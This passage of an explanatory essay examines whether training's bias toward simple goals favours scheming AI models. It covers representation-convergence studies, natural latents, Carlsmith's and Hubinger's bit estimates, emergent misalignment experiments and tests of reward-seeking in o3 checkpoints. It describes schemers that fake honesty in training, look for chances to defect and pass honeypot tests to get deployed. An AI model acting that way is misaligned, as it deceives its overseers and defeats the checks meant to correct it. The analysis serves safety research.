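Huh and colleagues' main test uses only distances, so rotations don't affect it. Given 1,000 captioned pictures, for example, the test finds the ten others nearest to each picture in the vision model's activations. It then finds the ten captions nearest to that picture's caption in the language model, and counts how many of them belong to the ten pictures already found. Unrelated models would agree on about 1% of the neighbours (10 ÷ 999). Huh and colleagues found that agreement rises as models improve.

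Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the points, instead of the nearest neighbours, give scores that rise with the number of neurons even when two models are unrelated. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers, so reporting the best-matching pair makes a high score by chance more likely.

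To correct for this, they shuffled the captions and compared the real scores with the scores that chance produced. The upward trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Other tests from 2026 reached different conclusions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) found that models' agreement about which items are neighbours collapses when the test set grows but the number of neighbours stays the same, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) separated which items are related from how far apart they are, and found that the relations converge even across the whole set of items.

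Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of this conflict comes from the tests requiring different amounts of agreement. With more pictures in the test set, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to each other, so the test depends on finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the test set, agreement stays nearly stable. They also found that most of the relations You and colleagues counted as shared are links between nearest neighbours, so that test largely repeats the neighbour test.

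Shi and colleagues argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between similarity and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, overall similarity still rose with size. They conclude that the stronger kind of convergence remains an open question. The evidence for some shared structure is good. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it overwhelming, but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to.

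### Natural latents

One possible answer is that models converge on concepts that any good predictor of the same world would be able to express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains these observations with hidden variables, or latents, and theirs may look nothing alike. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

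- Mediation: once you know the latent, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container roughly meets both conditions. A thermometer in either half gives the same reading, and once you know the temperature, the details of the molecules in one half give you almost no further information about those in the other.

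If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use to explain how the two parts are connected. Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, because it mediates between them. Alice's latent is part of that shared information, because either part alone is enough to determine it. So Bob's latent must contain Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee.

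Both results still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. Suppose Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches, and the more common side is nearly redundant because it is usually the same in both. The theorem implies that the bias almost completely determines the more common side, leaving at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

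This is the most precise account so far of why a network might share concepts with people, but it assumes a lot. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions, whereas someone who projects "green" and someone who projects "grue" disagree about emeralds after t. They must also agree on how to divide up their observations. Suppose the observations are small patches of a photograph of an emerald. Every patch shows that the stone is green, but none shows when someone first examined it, so green meets the redundancy condition and grue doesn't. If every patch also carried the date of that first examination, both would meet it. Green's advantage therefore depends on what the observer can detect, as it does under Scorzato's rule about measurement.

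The theorems also guarantee only that a translation exists, not that it is short. An honest model and a schemer could share every natural latent and still need descriptions of very different lengths for their goals.

### Would convergence answer Goodman?

Networks might agree because they learn from similar data. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work, including a 2025 study by Raugel and colleagues, attributes convergence to shared factors such as the training data, the scale of the models and what developers train them to do. Agreement between vision models and language models is harder to explain this way, since they may share no training files. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, and they tend to photograph the things they write about. A network trained on data that no human had selected would be a better test.

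Even if two networks agreed because of the world they were trained on, their agreement would not show whether they had learned green or grue. As long as t is in the future, every emerald in a set of test pictures is both green and grue, so the networks could agree about all of an emerald's neighbours whichever concept each had learned. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a puzzle of Fodor's, much like the one about the frog, to networks in general. Activity that dogs set off may represent dogs or "dogs, or horses in poor light". They suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses that activity. This could also help researchers tell an internal signal for "help" from one for "help if watched".

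Predicting what training will do requires less than Goodman asked for. If networks trained on human text reliably learn something like human concepts, English may be a fair guide to what they can represent easily, whether they learn those concepts because of the structure of the world or only because of shared habit. This gives some support to judging how simple goals are by their length in English, at least for goals about ordinary things that appear often in the training data.

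But the neighbour test doesn't support claims about a concept's length, the number of parameters it takes. The test works on separately trained networks because it ignores rotations, and rotations can change that number. It would rate the original network and the rotated one from the table as a perfect match, although reading off "help" takes a single weight in one network and two in the other.

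## How much simpler could a schemer's goal be inside a real network?

Nobody has a settled word list for a neural network, but Carlsmith still puts rough limits on how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. He works out one limit for storing a concept such as honesty, and a much lower one for turning a stored concept into a goal.

### From a million parameters to a pointer

He starts from GPT-4, which has something like a trillion parameters and seems able to represent a great many complex human concepts, including honesty, helpfulness and reward. Suppose that at most 1% of the parameters go to concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 of them. Then the average cost of such a concept is at most

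(1% × 1,000,000,000,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters.

Carlsmith thinks this is conservative, since an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. If the simplest schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network. Some concepts could take many more parameters than the average, but even one that took a hundred times as many would use only a ten-thousandth of the network.

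A schemer still has to represent honesty, though, because it has to understand honesty in order to fake it. Both kinds of model need the concept, so the comparison depends on how much extra complexity it takes to pursue it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Pleasure may well be the simpler concept, but it is not obvious that someone who understands both needs more machinery to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure. SGD may be able to reuse most of the parameters that represent a concept when it makes that concept guide behaviour.

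In toy models of AI goals, the extra part is a pointer that marks one concept in the world model as the thing to pursue. A more complicated concept doesn't in itself need a longer pointer, so a schemer's goal can be simpler only if some concepts are easier to point at than others. Carlsmith imagines a database that lists simpler concepts first, with pleasure at entry 15 and wabi-sabi at entry 125,355. In binary, 15 takes 4 digits and 125,355 takes 17, so the pointer to pleasure is 13 bits shorter.

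Carlsmith then drops the assumption that simple concepts come first and supposes only that some entries are easier to reach. If the specified goal is at entry 12,634 and reward is at entry 35,364, pointing to them takes 14 and 16 bits respectively. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so SGD could use any suitable goal in the first 100 entries, and pointing to it would take at most 7 bits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the simplicity argument, although he doubts that anyone should rely on the picture of pointers and databases.

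If networks store concepts as directions, that is another reason to doubt that a simpler goal would save a schemer much. A layer needs one weight per axis to read off a direction. In a residual stream with 5,000 axes, that means 5,000 weights for pleasure and 5,000 for wabi-sabi. Unless one of them happens to lie along only a few axes, a schemer would save no weights by wanting the simpler one, though it might still save something if its weights could be less exact.

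### Where the 50 bits come from

To estimate the largest possible difference in length between two goals' labels, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could become goals. 50 bits are enough to give each concept its own label. If the model's labels are about as short on average as possible, and the simplest goal for a non-schemer has a label of roughly average length, the schemer's label is at most about 50 bits shorter. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky and leaves them to others.

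If every label has exactly 50 bits, a schemer's goal is no shorter than any other. To get the full 50-bit gap, some concept must have a very short label. For example, one concept could have the 1-bit label "0", while every other label is "1" followed by 50 more bits, for a total of 51. But the concept with the short label need not be a schemer's goal, and a network trained as an assistant might well have its shortest label for helpfulness.

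The estimate also assumes that the intended goal is a single concept. If the network has to combine four concepts to express it, the pointers could take 200 bits, which is 100 more than for a two-concept goal like "gold forever".

Hubinger expects the intended goal to be hard to point at. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he mentions pointers to whatever is stored on a certain computer, whatever the person in a certain chair says, and whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. Each matches what the developers want in ordinary cases, but not when Bob is mistaken or someone else takes the chair. As with the duckling's rule, each correction takes more bits. A schemer has no such pointer to correct, since it does whatever it currently believes the developers want.

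The schemer's belief about what the developers want may come from a single concept in its world model. If so, an honest model with the same world model can point directly to that concept, which fits Carlsmith's estimate. If the schemer instead has to piece the answer together from scattered facts every time, there may be no single concept for a short pointer to pick out, which fits Hubinger's worry.

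### What a bit is worth

The importance of a schemer's simplicity advantage depends on how much less likely training is to produce a model that is one bit longer. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, as Hubinger's argument seems to assume, a 50-bit advantage means odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁵ to 1. If an extra bit matters far less than that, an advantage of fifty parameters out of a trillion could be negligible.

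Suppose each extra bit halves the probability p times. A gap of g bits then gives odds of 2ᵖᵍ to 1. The table uses Hubinger's two illustrative gaps, 10 and 10,000 bits, and Carlsmith's gap of 50 bits.

| Halvings per bit (p) | 10 bits | 50 bits | 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 10¹⁵ to 1 | 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 |
| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | 34 million to 1 | 10¹⁵⁰⁵ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 10³⁰¹ to 1 |
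| 0.01 | 1.07 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 10³⁰ to 1 |

A 50-bit gap hardly matters if the penalty is 0.01 per bit, but at 1 per bit it would settle the question unless something else favoured honest models just as strongly.

The only experiments that come close to measuring p, how much each bit of simplicity matters, used tiny networks with seven inputs. There, p was close to 1 when the bias toward simplicity was strong. But those bits measured how well a network's answers compressed, and nobody has measured how much a bit matters in a pointer.

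Carlsmith thinks simplicity helps mainly by freeing parameters for other uses, but in a made-up example, freeing 50 parameters barely lowers the loss. Suppose a language model's loss falls by 10% each time its size doubles. Adding 50 parameters to a trillion-parameter model would then lower its loss by about eight parts in a trillion. SGD estimates the loss from one batch at a time, and with a million tokens per batch, the random error in that estimate would be over a hundred million times larger than this reduction.

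An ideal Bayesian learner would detect the difference because it adds up evidence from every token. Over ten trillion tokens, with an average loss of 3 bits per token, the advantage comes to more than 200 bits. So one has to show not only that the saving is a tiny share of the network, but also that real training, unlike the ideal learner, doesn't accumulate tiny advantages.

### Physics or learned concepts?

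How much simpler a schemer's goal could be depends mainly on what the network has already learned. In discussion after his talk, Hubinger defended his argument with a limiting case in which the pressure for simplicity is so strong that the weights contain little more than a model of physics, and the network works out everything else in its activations each time it runs. The weights would then contain no concept of honesty for a goal to refer to. An honest model's objective would have to specify what the developers want in terms of physics, which could take an enormous number of bits, while a schemer would need only some simple long-term goal and the general ability to plan.

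Even Hubinger's examples of simple goals are not all short in this language. Hydrogen is any atom with one proton and gold is any atom with 79, so both have short definitions. But to define a stamp, a physicist would have to describe letters, governments and post offices.

A model that has learned from a vast amount of text is in a very different position. It has concepts of honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be an assistant, so an honest goal can refer to them. If K(goal | W) is the length of the shortest description of a goal for someone who already has the world model W, then

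K(intended goal | physics) could be hundreds of thousands of bits, while

K(intended goal | what the model learned from text) could be 50 bits or fewer.

The invariance theorem cannot reconcile these figures, because a translator from the text-trained model's language into the language of physics has to include definitions of the human concepts.

Real networks are much closer to the second case. A network that stored only physics would have to reconstruct the Earth, the English language and its own developers before it could answer a question, and the laws of physics alone do not determine which planets exist. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it does better if it stores what it uses often. The huge gap in Hubinger's limiting case is therefore a poor guide to today's models, although a gap of a few dozen bits is still possible.

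Jan Betley makes a similar choice of language for practical reasons. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) suggests that a language that "better corresponds to the training dynamics" could describe these models better. That would be the kind of reason Goodman wanted for preferring one vocabulary to another.

### Would training produce a model that wants hydrogen?

If simplicity makes schemers likely, it should also determine what they want. Suppose SGD selects very strongly for simple goals, it favours schemers because their goals can be simpler, and the path training takes makes no difference. Carlsmith argues that we should then expect a schemer with an extremely simple long-term goal, perhaps the simplest there is. If that goal is "maximise hydrogen", the schemer will want hydrogen even if training was all about gold coins and never drew attention to hydrogen.

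Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. In the usual stories about schemers, a model trained to collect gold coins ends up wanting gold things over all time, or to follow its curiosity forever. These goals come from something in training. Human goals also have an understandable connection to the reproductive success that evolution selected for, although Carlsmith notes that the results of evolution may depend heavily on the path it takes.

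The evidence is mixed on whether the path training takes affects the final model. Hubinger cites experiments in which copies of the language model BERT, trained further on the same data, sometimes behaved very differently on related tasks. He also cites small networks that get arithmetic wrong for a long time and then always settle on the exact rule. He leans slightly towards the view that the path matters little.

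Whatever is salient in training might become simpler for the network. That would avoid the hydrogen prediction, but it would also make the specified goal and reward simpler. A schemer could still have the simplest goal if something else prominent in training were easier to point at, but the schemer's simplicity advantage would probably shrink.

A very strong bias towards simplicity could also remove a model's reason to scheme. A schemer plays along partly to stop training from changing its goal, but this does not protect the goal if SGD keeps simplifying it anyway. Hubinger replied that the model might still play along because there is some chance that its goal is the one the bias favours. Carlsmith doubts that this would persuade a model that can tell its goal is not the simplest.

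### The cost of scheming itself

The comparison so far has assumed that both kinds of model have the same machinery for planning. If Carlsmith is right that some of a schemer's extra reasoning takes up parameters as well as running time, the schemer could lose its claimed advantage of 50 parameters. For example, a specialised circuit for recognising chances to defect would outweigh that advantage if it used more than 50 parameters that an honest model did not need. Nobody knows how large such a circuit would be, and a planner that already handles long chains of reasoning in other tasks might not need one.

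Reward-seekers avoid some of this added complexity. A schemer already works out what will earn reward, and a model could pursue the result of that calculation without any further goal. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a schemer may never need to do anything in training except get reward, so its other tendencies could weaken from lack of use. They add that the network would be simpler without the circuitry that stops it from pursuing reward in situations that never come up in training.

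Hubinger thinks that few models will literally care about reward, because "the reward signal" is hard to specify. It could mean the result of a mathematical function or the state of certain transistors. This is a real difficulty for a network with only a model of physics, but a smaller one for a network trained on a lot of text about how developers train AI systems. Experiments on recent models suggest that some of them reason about what will score well.

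### Why misbehaviour spreads

Work on emergent misalignment comes closest to directly measuring which disposition is simpler for a network. Researchers train a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, and it starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The training data fit "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful in general" equally well, so the data alone don't explain why the model learns the general disposition.

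Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied this in work from 2025 onwards. To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. They found that the general solution was more efficient than this narrow one, meaning that a change to the model of a given size fitted the training data better. It was also more stable, meaning that the fit suffered less when they added random noise to that change.

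Efficiency in this sense is close to parameter simplicity, with the existing network as the reference language. A small change is enough to make the model harmful in general, presumably because the model already represents something like harmfulness. The measure also avoids a problem with counting parameters, since rotating a layer's axes doesn't alter the size of a change.

The changes can be very small. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by the same group showing that a single rank-1 adapter can produce the effect. Such an adapter multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a matrix of weights. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, that takes 10,000 numbers, compared with the matrix's 25 million. This supports Carlsmith's view that it takes little to make a concept guide behaviour once the network has learned it, although 10,000 is far more than his 50.

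In an independent test, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow training task to look for solutions that ordinary training might have missed. They found no strong runs that stayed better aligned on other subjects with a similar or lower training loss. They could also use a model's activations on particular questions before the training to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. So what a model already represents seems to affect where the bad behaviour spreads.

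Other results suggest the effect is less robust. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that scores for identical answers can change substantially with the judge or threshold, and that researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects.

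None of these models was a schemer. The misaligned models gave the bad answers they were trained to give and had no need to hide anything. The experiments show that a general disposition can be simpler than one confined to a single subject, but this is only indirect evidence about schemers. An honest model's disposition to be honest is general, and so is a schemer's goal, which it pursues in every situation. A fair comparison would need two models that behave identically in training and differ only in why they do so.

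### Does more reinforcement learning make models follow the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that comparison. The researchers wanted to know whether a model does what its users or developers want or what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The model's behaviour looks the same either way when the two agree, so they changed what the model believed about each.

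Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents left out how AI models behave so that the copies would not simply imitate a model in the text. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

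They applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint breaks the promise | 40% | 24% |
| Later checkpoint breaks the promise | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the earlier checkpoint and by about 68 at the later one. A similar trend appeared in coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between other parties, such as users and EU law, the results stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

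It was important to give the parties conflicting preferences. In early tests, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please its users. The researchers also checked the final method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short coding tasks, it identified the right party each time.

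These results are good evidence that this run made the model more sensitive to what it thought its grader wanted. They do not show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include models that want a grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence. Both a schemer and a model with no plans beyond its next score would therefore count as reward-seekers on this test. Telling them apart would require testing what the model does when it believes no grader can affect it any more.

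A reward-seeker can behave as intended, but for the wrong reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat by writing code to pass particular tests, but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. Conversely, a system can exploit its reward without having any concept of reward, as the boat did in a well-known experiment when it spun in circles to collect points.

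The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not overturn the result for o3.

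### Which traits spread?

Biologists use the Price equation to work out how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. In a simple form, it is

change in the average trait = (covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness) + transmission.

The covariance is positive if the trait tends to go with high fitness, which here means high reward. Transmission covers changes in the trait itself as it is passed on. Suppose half of a model's answers show some habit, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. Dividing the covariance, 0.05, by the average reward, 0.5, gives 0.1, so selection raises the habit's share from 50% to 60%.

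The experiment trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked three internal features found by a sparse autoencoder. At the start, one feature was correlated with reward, one with doing badly, and one was neutral. Each feature's starting correlation matched the direction in which it changed, though the size and course of the changes differed. When the trait scores were held fixed so that only selection could act, the equation accurately described what happened.

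This result applies to traits in general, including scheming. If a schemer and an honest model earn the same reward in every training situation, the covariance between scheming and reward is zero, so selection by reward favors neither. Any difference must come from how common each was at the start or from the way updates change the network, which is where a preference for simple goals could enter.

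Reward-seeking is different because it can earn more reward in unfamiliar situations. *Physics of RL* explores this in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking starts out rare but works in many environments. If the training is diverse enough, reward-seeking takes over even from a very low starting probability, because it keeps earning more reward. Each tenfold drop in that starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by about the same factor.

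Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called the trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Scheming also works across environments, but this prediction does not imply that training favours it over seeking reward for its own sake when both earn the same reward.

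### Where simplicity fits among the other pressures

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model combines these considerations. It describes an AI in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any trash it sees. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. In the model, which patterns guide an AI after training depends on how strongly training selects for each one and how likely each was apart from that selection. Mallen and Shlegeris call the second factor an implicit prior, and simplicity is part of it.

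In their basic model, three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible under selection: seeking reward or something closely tied to being selected, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the right behaviour. If the reward is flawed, the intended motivation does somewhat worse than these, but it can still survive because today's models often fail to discover behaviours that would earn more reward.

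Several priors then favour different motivations. Counting favours schemers over reward-seekers. Speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, because reward-seekers can skip the reasoning about why reward is useful, and it may favour simple habits over both. The intended motivation may have a high prior if developers describe it clearly and the model has learned to imitate people. A 50-bit difference in goal length would be one more consideration, and its weight would depend on how much each extra bit counts against a goal.

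Some priors, such as the habits a model picks up from imitating text, fade if enough reinforcement learning works against them. The tendency for a means to become an end does not fade, because pursuing reward for its own sake earns just as much as pursuing it for the sake of something else. A preference for short goals should also last when the models being compared earn the same reward.

Even a small difference in reward could outweigh a schemer's advantage in simplicity. Suppose its goal is simpler by the full 50 bits and each extra bit of complexity halves a goal's odds. The schemer then starts with odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 in its favor. If it occasionally wastes effort looking for chances to defect, and this cuts its odds by 1% at each training step, the advantage disappears after about 3,450 steps, a small part of a large training run.

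Developers add further selection when they test a finished model and retrain it if they dislike the results. For example, they might offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward would take the offer and reveal its goal. A schemer that wants to be deployed would have a reason to refuse, so repeated testing could remove reward-seekers and leave the more competent schemers.
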